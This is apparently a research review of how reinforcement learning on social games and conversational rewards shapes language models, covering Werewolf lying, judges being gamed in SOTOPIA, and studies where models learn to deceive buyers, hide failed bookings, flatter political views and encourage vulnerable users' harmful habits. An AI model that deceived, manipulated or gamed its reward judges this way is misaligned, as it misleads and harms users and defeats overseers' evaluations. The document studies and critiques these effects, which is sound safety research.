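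To measure persuasion, Zhang and colleagues had the other players vote on a proposed Avalon team before and after reading the trained model's message. Comparing the two votes measures the message's effect fairly directly. Over training, the share of votes that ended as the model intended rose by 10.6 to 21.3 percentage points across five models. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why the messages worked. A model might persuade others with evidence, with confidence and repetition, or by exploiting a quirk of the models reading its messages.

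Persuasion can also hurt a player who suspects the wrong people. Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B, without training it further, to plan how to influence the other players, and its win rate on the villagers' side fell from 21% to 12%. The win rate rose to 34% when they also prompted the model to write down its beliefs about the roles.

Some roles require deception. The Minion in one-night Werewolf, for example, knows who the werewolf is and tries to get someone else voted out. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the Minion when the others voted for an innocent player it had chosen. The Minion's success rose by 2.1 to 28.7 points, depending on the model, so this skill was harder to train reliably than influence over team votes.

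Xu, Gu and colleagues saw lying develop over successive rounds. Some of their early werewolves gave away their own role, while later ones claimed to be the Seer, invented investigation results and defended their teammates. Jiang and colleagues also found that werewolves hid their identity in self-play.

These lies are legitimate moves, and a werewolf that always told the truth would play badly. Ye and colleagues compare the lies to bluffing in poker and argue that the behavior should stay within games, but their experiments don't test whether it does.

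Coordination is probably important in Zhang and colleagues' strongest result. They trained one model to play everyone on the same side, using the reward

R = λ_read R_read + λ_inf R_inf + λ_aux R_aux − penalties

R_read scores guesses about roles, and R_inf scores whether the other players act as the model intended. R_aux rewards useful events such as eliminating a werewolf. Penalties apply to invalid outputs and forbidden disclosures of secret information. Winning isn't part of the reward, but in nine-player Werewolf the villagers' win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95% during training.

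The trained villagers also won 72% to 96% of games against nine different models playing the werewolves, with the lowest rate against Kimi-K2.5 and the highest against Qwen3-4B. But every villager was a copy of the same model, and copies may vote together when different models would not. Voting as a block may explain much of the villagers' success, since their guesses about the werewolves were only moderately accurate in these games (F1 scores of 0.52 to 0.64). Testing the model with unfamiliar teammates, like the frozen crewmate Sarkar and colleagues used during training, would help separate persuasion from agreement among copies.

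### Unfamiliar players, new rules and people

A win rate depends heavily on the other players and on the role. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), an Avalon agent based on Qwen3-8B won 63.6% of its games against GPT-5.4 on the Evil side but only 26.9% on the Good side. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), a Werewolf agent with a 72B model trained by GRPO won 84% of its games as a werewolf and 34% as a villager. An average over both sides can hide poor play on one of them.

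Opponents' mistakes can also inflate an agent's ranking. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyzes a competition that included Secret Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and drew 944 agents from 76 teams. A few models made so many invalid moves that an agent could rise in the rankings by outlasting them rather than by playing well.

Ye and colleagues tested their model on new rules by replacing the Guard role with a Hunter, who can shoot another player when eliminated. The 72B model still outperformed the imitation model, averaging 56.3% to its 50.7%. But its lead over GPT-4o almost disappeared. GPT-4o averaged 56.0% and won 54% of their direct games. The pool of opponents had also changed slightly, but much of the earlier advantage seems to have been specific to the training rules.

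Some Werewolf agents also played with people. Xu, Yu and colleagues recruited 160 players and compared an agent with a person in the same seat, with six people in the other seats. The people knew which player was the AI. The agent and the person each won 52% of their games, while the language model without the trained policy won 42%.

Ye and colleagues' 72B model played 20 games against teams of people who had each played more than 1,000 games. It won 5 of 10 as the villagers and 7 of 10 as the werewolves. Twelve wins in 20 games is consistent with a true win rate from about 36% to 81%, so the result shows that the model can compete with experienced players, but not that it is better than they are. In 30 games with people and models mixed at random, its win rate was 61.8%, compared with an average of 54% for the people.

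The human players also had to judge whether each of the other players was human. They were right about GPT-4o 76.6% of the time, but about the trained model only 48.9% of the time, which is close to chance. Most of the trained model's humanlike behavior came from imitating human games, since people were right about the imitation model only 53.0% of the time.

Lies that work on models don't always work on people. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, human players often found AI werewolves suspicious even when other AI players believed them, and the werewolves won less often when a person was playing. The seven werewolf wins reported by Ye and colleagues suggest that later models may have overcome this weakness, though the sample was only ten games.

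Zhang and colleagues collected blinded ratings of complete games but didn't test their model in games with people. Training raised the average rating for overall quality from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5. The rating for humanlike play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance. The paper describes the raters as human. But it also checks whether the results hold without the games in which Qwen3.7-Plus was both an opponent and the "scalable evaluator", so a language model apparently supplied many of the ratings.

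### Transfer outside the game

If hidden-role games teach a general ability to understand people, training on them should also help with other social tasks. *GIFT* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Who's the Spy, a game in which one player has a slightly different secret word from everyone else. The players give clues about their words and vote on who the odd one out is. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on this game alone and compared them with models trained on tic-tac-toe or mathematics. The table shows win rates in Who's the Spy and scores on a social-reasoning benchmark.

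| Training | Who's the Spy, 1.5B | Social reasoning, 1.5B | Who's the Spy, 7B | Social reasoning, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 27.6% | 25.0% | 75.4% |
| Who's the Spy | 33.0% | 60.7% | 37.0% | 74.9% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 21.0% | 64.1% | 33.0% | 76.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.0% | 65.9% | 18.0% | 75.9% |

The small model's social-reasoning score more than doubled after training on Who's the Spy, but it rose even more after training on tic-tac-toe or mathematics. The gain therefore can't be credited to practice in reading other players. The model may instead have become better at following instructions or formatting its answers correctly. The 7B model, which started from a much higher score, improved at the game but not on the social-reasoning benchmark.

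Lyu and colleagues also added Who's the Spy to a training mixture of mathematics, tic-tac-toe and simple matrix games. With their preferred training method, the social-reasoning score fell by 1.2 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.7 points for the larger one.

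## How judges of social goals are gamed

The program that runs a game of Werewolf stores everyone's role, so a player can't win just by seeming to have won. In SOTOPIA, by contrast, a language model reads the transcript and judges how far each agent has reached its goal. Reinforcement learning usually raises this judge's scores, but human ratings of the trained agents' conversations improve less, and in one important comparison they barely improve.

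### What a transcript leaves out

A judge can score only what the partner wrote, which may not reflect what the partner thought. In one of Yu and colleagues' sample conversations, a model trained with Sotopia-RL plays Micah, a member of a support group. His goal is to advise Giselle, who has social anxiety, without giving an overwhelming amount of information. Giselle praises his first two answers and asks for more, and the paper presents the conversation as a success. But a real person who felt overwhelmed might reply just as politely, so the transcript may not show whether Micah met his goal.

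Claims about the world are equally hard to check. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples of persuasion in OMAR, Noah worries that an unusual flower arrangement will collapse at a windy wedding. Another speaker replies that, as an architect, they understand designs that are both attractive and sturdy and "can certainly figure out a plan". Jiang and colleagues present this as an example of skill, although the quoted reply contains no plan and any plan would never be tested in real wind.

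If a judge gives slightly too much credit for warmth, confidence or length, training will make utterances with those qualities more common, even if the model has no intention to cheat. The scoring instructions can add to the problem. Yu and colleagues use GPT-4o to label utterances for training, and tell it that an effective utterance is one that leads to a positive response from the partner. Language models tend to be agreeable, so a positive response may be weak evidence that the utterance was effective.

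Jiang and colleagues list reward hacking among the core challenges of their method. Their remedy is to have GPT-5 screen each utterance, which can catch strange language but not a fluent promise that the speaker would never keep. Strategic commitment, one of the measures they use to compare models, gives points for using promises to win cooperation. This measure was not used in training, but a GPT-5 model judged all their evaluations, and a GPT-5 model had also supplied the training reward. Anything the model had learned about getting higher scores from the training judge could therefore have raised its evaluation scores too.

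### The widening gap in SOTOPIA-π

Wang, Yu and colleagues were the first to report that a SOTOPIA judge overrated the agents it had helped to train. They compared GPT-4's goal ratings with human ratings on 28 hard conversations per model. The table shows how far GPT-4's average exceeded the human average and how closely the two sets of ratings correlated.

| Model | GPT-4's average minus human average | Correlation |
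|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Imitation only | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 as the agent | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Over the full training, GPT-4's rating rose by 2.46 points and the human rating by 1.40, a little more than half as much. For knowledge, GPT-4's rating rose from 2.75 to 3.43, while the human rating fell from 1.23 to 1.09.

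Most of the growth in the gap came from imitation, which widened it by 0.91 points, although Wang, Yu and colleagues link the growth to their use of GPT-4's goal scores in training. Self-reinforcement, in which the model learned from its own highest-rated conversations, added only 0.15 after imitation and 0.28 without it. The imitation data had also been filtered using GPT-4's scores, so the judge had some influence there too. The small model may also have picked up GPT-4's style faster than its skill, and GPT-4 may have given credit for the style. A simple preference for its own style wouldn't fully explain the gap, because GPT-4 overrated the imitator by twice as much as it overrated itself.

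The human ratings are imprecise. Judging from the reported test, the 1.40-point gain has a standard error of about 0.7 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Raters also disagreed so strongly about roughly a fifth of the conversations that the researchers discarded those ratings and collected new ones.

### Sotopia-RL's claim of no reward hacking

Yu and colleagues conclude that their gains do not come from reward hacking. They would count a gain as reward hacking if it appeared with only one partner or one judge, or if it did not carry over to interactions with people. They tested the model with five judges and five partners on the hard scenarios. The table shows the gain in goal score over the imitation-trained model for training on the goal reward alone and for the full method, which adds rewards for relationship and knowledge. They used the imitation-trained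 model as the partner when varying the judge, and GPT-4o as the judge when varying the partner.

| Model used | As judge: goal only | As judge: full | As partner: goal only | As partner: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.45 | +1.05 | +0.66 | +1.48 |
| GPT-4 | +0.59 | +1.49 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.43 | +1.29 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | +0.92 | −0.43 | +0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.30 | +0.86 | −0.08 | +0.76 |
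| Imitation-trained model | – | – | +0.45 | +0.99 |

Scores improved with all five judges, so the model had not merely learned a quirk of GPT-4o. The results with different partners are less reassuring. With Claude as partner, the full method gained only 0.17 points, less than the gap between the two scores the paper reports for it with GPT-4o as partner and judge (7.17 and 7.39). With two of the five partners, training on the goal reward alone left the model worse than imitation did.

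The five judges are also less independent than they seem, because all of them are language models reading the same transcripts. Yu and colleagues report that different models' labels for individual utterances correlate at more than 0.7, which they take as a sign of reliability. But a bias shared by the models would also make their labels agree, and switching between models would not expose that bias.

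People should be better at exposing a shared bias. Four raters scored conversations from three versions of the model without knowing which was which:

| Training | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.674 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.754 |
| Full method | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.866 |

The two scores rose by about the same amount from the first row to the second. From the second to the third, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.60 and the human score by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues credit the extra dimensions with reducing reward hacking, but the two scores diverged at this step.

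The rising correlation doesn't contradict this. Correlation measures whether two raters put conversations in the same order and space them similarly, not whether they agree on the level. If a judge gave every conversation 2 points more than people did, the correlation would be 1. GPT-4o could therefore have become better at telling good conversations from bad ones while also inflating all their scores more.

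We can't tell from this comparison how much of the 0.60 is real. People rated 28 conversations per version, and in SOTOPIA-π that number gave a standard error of about 0.7. GPT-4o's averages are identical to those the paper reports for the full hard set of 140 conversations, so the two columns probably cover different samples. The paper also describes collecting human ratings for the imitation-trained model but doesn't report its score, so the gains over imitation can't be checked against human ratings. The raters only read conversations between language models. Nobody tested the model in conversation with people, although that was part of Yu and colleagues' definition.

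Length is one possible reason for the gap:

| | Imitation | Goal reward only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per utterance | 37 | 52 | 77 |
| Turns per conversation | 14.4 | 19.4 | 19.6 |

SOTOPIA ends a conversation after 20 turns, and the fully trained model almost always reached that limit. If it spoke in half of the turns, it wrote about 750 words per conversation, compared with about 270 after imitation training. Yu and colleagues cite these figures to show that the model had not collapsed into short stock replies. But the model could also have learned to write more because the judge favored long, warm and informative speeches. Longer speeches don't always score higher, though. Gong and colleagues raised an untrained model's goal score just by asking it to be concise. Yu and colleagues could have tested the effect of length by shortening the trained model's utterances without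 changing their content and having GPT-4o score them again.

### A retest with stronger partners

Wang, Wang and colleagues retrained Sotopia-RL for comparison with their own method, SocialRL. They used the same 7B model but a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and newer partners. These are the goal scores on the hard scenarios:

| Partner | Imitation | Sotopia-RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.17 | 6.92 | +1.75 |
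| Qwen3-8B | 3.94 | 4.68 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.49 | 4.43 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.11 | 4.34 | −0.77 |

Sotopia-RL had a large advantage with the weakest partner and a clear disadvantage with the strongest. The same judge scored all four rows, so a general bias toward the trained model's style can't explain the reversal. Friendly persistence may work on a small model but not on GPT-5.5. The deficit with GPT-5.5 is about twice the standard deviation of either score over five repeats, so random variation between conversations is unlikely to explain it.

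A rival group ran this test and had a reason to tune its own method more carefully, and the test covers only 14 scenarios. On the full set of 90, Sotopia-RL trailed imitation by a smaller margin with GPT-5.5, 6.49 to 6.87. On the 259 scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, it achieved its goal in 60.5% of conversations, compared with 57.9% for imitation.

SocialRL had a similar weakness. On the hard scenarios, it raised Qwen3-8B's goal score from 6.12 to 7.66 when the partner was another Qwen3-8B but lowered the score when the partner was GPT-5.5. A test with several partners is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform with partners stronger than those included.

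### Which weaknesses training finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses, and training won't necessarily find the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The researchers trained a 1.5B model with GRPO, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. For each trick they first calculated its exposure:

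exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of outputs in a training step (256 in their experiments), p is the share of the starting model's outputs that use the trick, and f is how often the judge accepts it. A trick that appears in 2% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A trick that appears in 0.1% of outputs and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about once every four steps. Training is therefore likely to reinforce the first trick sooner.

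Models exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick they exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the trick that fooled the judge most often. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how safe it was from exploitation. On hard problems, models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

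Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When legitimate solutions are rare, a trick may be the only output in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule to reject one trick, and each time the model found another.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 outputs contained one of these tricks, so the researchers had to plant them in the model's fine-tuning data. The equivalents in conversation are praise, agreement and elaboration. Chat models already produce these often, so they could frequently trigger even a mild bias in the judge from the start of training. This is an extrapolation from judges that accept or reject an answer, whereas social judges usually give graded scores.

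A larger model might also work out what its judge rewards. If reinforcement learning strengthened a general tendency to seek high scores from whatever judge is used, and not just particular tricks, the model might adapt to a new judge as soon as it learned what that judge rewarded.

### How well the defenses hold up

Scoring relationship and knowledge as well as the goal should make it harder to raise the reward with a single trick. The extra dimensions helped across partners, since Yu and colleagues' full method beat imitation with all five partners and goal-only training did not. But one judge scores all three dimensions from the same text, so a long, friendly and informative speech can raise all three scores.

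Training on several dimensions at once also made models worse at keeping secrets than training on any one of them. Over the 90 scenarios, models trained on only the goal, relationship or knowledge reward scored between −0.03 and −0.06 for keeping secrets, where 0 means that nothing leaked. The model trained on all three scored −0.61, and models trained with double weight on one of the three scored between −0.74 and −1.31. The reward did not include secret-keeping, so it could get worse while the rewarded dimensions improved.

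Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced vague ratings with specific yes-or-no questions. Their goal judge must quote the partner's agreement, which blocks the easiest exploit, declaring success without that agreement. The instructions for scoring individual utterances also warn against mistaking the partner's approval for progress and against rewarding padded replies.

A strict rule can still measure the wrong thing. In the two board-game conversations, only the trained Ethan got credit for reaching the goal, although the untrained Ethan's group ended up with the stricter time limit. The judge's instructions count not bringing up the goal as a failure, so an agent that tactfully lets its partner solve the problem gets no credit. Training on this rule favors explicit requests and agreement, even when the result is no better.

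The criteria for individual utterances are weaker still. In a single response, the scoring model writes the criteria, checks them and sets the weights of the six dimensions. It has already seen the utterance, so it could choose criteria that suit it. Each dimension has only two to four criteria, so one generous mark raises that dimension's score by 0.25 to 0.5.

Testing a trained model with new judges can reveal a trick that works only on the judge used in training. Sotopia-RL passed this test. Switching judges during training might keep the model from learning such tricks, though it wouldn't remove biases that the judges share. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Wang, Wang and colleagues tried it.

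Wang, Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate 100 conversations and compared their average ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.930 for goal achievement, 0.946 for the change in the relationship and 0.816 for 497 scores of individual utterances. If the human verdicts on the goal were yes or no, like the automatic ones, and evenly split, a correlation of 0.930 would mean that the two disagreed on only three or four of the 100 conversations.

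These figures are high, but finding an explicit agreement in a transcript is easier than deciding whether someone got what they wanted. The utterance scores are the least accurate of the three, and they also matter most in training because they can add up to more than the reward for achieving the goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn that reward models that score individual reasoning steps can be severely hacked during reinforcement learning because their scores are noisier. They also note that accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well a reward model works in training.

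A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus an independent error, that both follow a bell curve, and that their standard deviations are 2 points and 1 point. The correlation between judge and human is then

2 / √(2² + 1²) ≈ 0.89

If we select conversations that the judge scores 2.5 points above average, people will, on average, score them only 2 points above. The other 0.5 points are the judge's error, because selecting for high scores picks some conversations that are good and some that the judge happens to overrate.

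Training can do more damage than selection, because it changes which conversations occur. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a trick that makes the judge give 5 points too many. The trick would add only 0.005 points to the average score, and an audit of 100 conversations would miss it about nine times out of ten. If training made the trick appear in half of all conversations, it would add 2.5 points. The judge would not have changed, but its earlier agreement with people would be weak evidence that it scores the new conversations accurately.

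An audit should use conversations from the trained model and be repeated as training continues. In SOTOPIA-π, an audit of the untrained model alone would have found a correlation of 0.76 and an overrating of about a third of a point. By the end of training, the correlation had fallen to 0.58 and the overrating had grown to nearly a point and a half. Wang, Wang and colleagues don't specify which models produced the 100 conversations in their audit.

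## Deception and manipulation learned from conversational rewards

In 2017, Lewis and colleagues had one of their agents negotiate with a person over how to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing. The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, and the person refused. The agent then said it needed only the hats, and the person agreed. The agent got all 10 of its possible points and the person got 6. Because the agent had first asked for books it didn't need, giving them up looked like a concession.

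The researchers report numerous cases like this but don't count them. Nobody programmed the tactic, and the people whose dialogues the agent first learned to imitate were mostly honest. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the agent's weights to earn more points. Before each message, the agent also generated ten candidates, simulated five endings for each and sent the one with the best average score. A misleading message that an imitator would rarely produce can get the best score, so both the training and the planning may have contributed.

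Lewis and colleagues point out that deceit requires a hypothesis about what the other side believes. Their agent may not have needed one, since asking for a lot and then giving up worthless items can earn points without any model of the partner's mind. It's also debatable whether the opening was deceptive, because it contained no false statement and people often start a negotiation by asking for too much. The person also complained that the ball was worth nothing when it was worth 2 points.

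### Measuring what a listener comes to believe

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. In one of their four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Five facts about the house matter, such as whether it has a garage or a backyard. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs about them before the conversation and after each of the seller's messages. The researchers define belief misalignment as

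M = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

where φ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, b₀ and bₙ are the buyer's beliefs at the start and the end, and n is the number of messages from the seller. The double bars add up the differences, which here gives the number of facts the buyer has wrong. If the buyer is wrong about one fact at the start and three after four messages, M is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A negative score means that the buyer ended up better informed.

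This definition requires neither a false statement nor an intention to deceive. Abdulhai and colleagues compared it with four older measures, using ratings that 20 people gave to 60 dialogues:

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating of deceptiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
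| Falsehood count | Share of messages that the judge considers false | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change per message, in any direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the beliefs move per message | 0.79 |

Deceptive regret came a close second even though it can't tell informing from misleading, so the correlations are only a rough guide.

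Because belief misalignment subtracts the errors the listener started with, it also scores a speaker zero for knowingly leaving a false belief uncorrected. In the paper's own example of deception by omission, a charity worker never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The researchers attribute the dialogue's score of 0.25 to that silence. But according to the paper's belief estimates, the donor already believed at the start that the charity had helped 100 children, so the silence didn't add to it. The score rose because the donor came to believe, wrongly, that the charity had high administrative costs and that its planned kitchen wasn't real. Both errors make the charity look worse, which a dishonest fundraiser would be unlikely to want.

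Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceive in about 26% of their messages without being told to. That matches the average deception count over the four tasks, which ranged from 12% for nutrition advice to 40% for Lewis and colleagues' bargaining game. Belief misalignment averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they aren't rates and don't show how much deception there was. Raw scores in the house task ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the researchers rescaled them linearly, a conversation that left the buyer as well informed as before would score 0.67, and a lower score would mean that the buyer had learned something true.

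One such comparison is between base models and versions trained to follow instructions. For Llama-3.1-70B, misalignment fell from 0.52 to 0.33 on nutrition advice but rose from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task, where a misinformed buyer may help the seller. The paper describes a similar rise in the bargaining game, but its table doesn't show one for these models. The 70B score stayed at 0.31, and the 8B score fell from 0.33 to 0.16.

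Manipulation is broader than deception, since someone can manipulate a person through fear or flattery without creating a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes it along four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it plans to, whether the person is unaware of the attempt, and whether the influence does harm. The person's unawareness separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, in which people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind. This unawareness is hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

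### Why a goal reward favors useful false beliefs

Of the four, incentives are the easiest to find in a training setup. Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward during training. Rewarding an agent for reaching a goal in conversation nearly always creates such an incentive, because the agent's messages affect what its partner believes, and those beliefs affect the partner's decision, which determines the reward.

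Suppose a house has no backyard. If the seller admits this, 30% of buyers come to see it, and if the seller claims there is one, 60% come. The reward is 1 for a viewing and 0 otherwise. In a GRPO group with ten honest replies and ten false ones, about three honest replies and six false ones lead to a viewing. The group's mean reward is 0.45 and its standard deviation is about 0.50, so the false replies have an average advantage of 0.30 and the honest ones −0.30, and training makes false replies more common. If buyers preferred a house without a backyard, training would make honest replies more common instead.

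The seller's penalty for lying would have to average more than 0.3 per lie to reverse the result. If a checker catches only half the lies, the penalty for each one it catches must exceed 0.6.

In their paper on Sotopia-RL, Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim may secure a better outcome in a negotiation, and use this to argue that the quality of an utterance is only loosely related to success. But their credit scheme could give full credit to a lie that secures the deal, and their final reward leaves out SOTOPIA's score for following social rules. The reward does include the relationship score, which may discourage lies that the partner discovers, but there is no reason for that score to fall if the partner never finds out.

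*IB-RL* (2026) uses the 2017 bargaining game, still rewards the agent only for its own points, and prompts the model to "concede low-value items strategically".

An incentive to deceive doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to, because training can reinforce lying only if the model sometimes lies, and models with safety training seldom do at first.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The most detailed evidence that reward can overcome safety training comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings its customers give. There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all:

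| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling, theft or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To say it succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
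| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They then updated the chatbot's weights with KTO, the reinforcement method Ye and colleagues used for Werewolf, and collected new conversations from the updated chatbot.

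The original model behaved well except in some advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from work, and the trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to hide it. Training Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters also made harmful behavior much more common.

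These results assume that every user rewards bad behavior. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy talk, so they divided the users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while advising everyone else appropriately.

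Further experiments tested what the model needed in order to tell the groups apart. In these, half of the users were vulnerable:

- When the only difference in the profiles was a liking for red or blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red. It did so faster than when the profiles described people as gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more careful.
- When there were no profiles and the first messages gave little away, the model struggled to separate the groups in conversations of one turn but managed in conversations of two.
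- When both groups started with identical messages, so that only their later replies could differ, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

The experiment with colors shows that a model can learn to target users without understanding vulnerability, because any cue that predicts a good rating is enough. Targeting can still look like a sinister use of theory of mind, and in the last experiment the model did have to infer something about the user from what the user said.

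Williams and colleagues also asked the model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning, which it hadn't done in training. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. Their prompt pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, so the model may have made up these justifications on request.

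### What the safeguards did

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced harmful behavior only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Even without the safeguard, these tests were poor at detecting the problem. A model trained with only vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model, and one trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently. A developer who relied on the tests could therefore conclude that the safeguard had worked better than it had.

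In the second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking environment, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter, GPT-4o-mini, let many of these conversations through, even though it could see the error message and its instructions described hiding an error as deceptive. In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

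### Competing for customers and contracts

In a market, the reward comes from an audience choosing between rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One method, like SOTOPIA-π, used supervised fine-tuning on selected examples, in this case the versions that most readers preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

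The table shows results for the second method. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the trained model to the untrained one. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
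| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80.

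The headline figures in El and Zou's paper make the link between better performance and deception look stronger than it is. The paper pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased deceptive pitches by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of all pitches. The election figures combine results from different models.

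In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a client's contract, each with a private profile of its real abilities. After one session, the agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions, while its weights stay fixed. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only the public claims, and an auditor, who compares those claims with the profiles.

The researchers tested six leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the average win rate rose from about 6% to 37% after the agents revised them. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%. However, the agents had already made at least one deceptive claim in 88% of sessions before revising anything. They could also see their rivals' bids when they revised their instructions, which might have helped them win without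 lying more.

Ying and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that deception wins. Gemini won every contract after they told it to revise its instructions toward honesty. But the auditor counted more than five deceptive claims per session, spread over fewer turns, compared with fewer than four after a revision without such guidance. The honesty guidance evidently changed how the agent deceived more than whether it did. Strategies revised toward deception transferred better to new contracts, winning all of them for Gemini and Qwen, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%.

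### Training with a penalty for deception

A good enough measure of deception can become part of the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in the house task, using about 9,700 dialogue pairs for training and 2,400 for testing. They compared two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and the older, simpler REINFORCE, with KTO and with supervised fine-tuning on selected dialogues.

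| Model or training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, maximize task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, minimize deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both aims | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, minimize deception | 0.41 | 0.20 |
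| PPO, minimize deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO lowered misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Prompting models to be truthful was much less reliable. It lowered Gemma-2-27B's score from 0.48 to 0.33 but raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 0.67 to 0.75.

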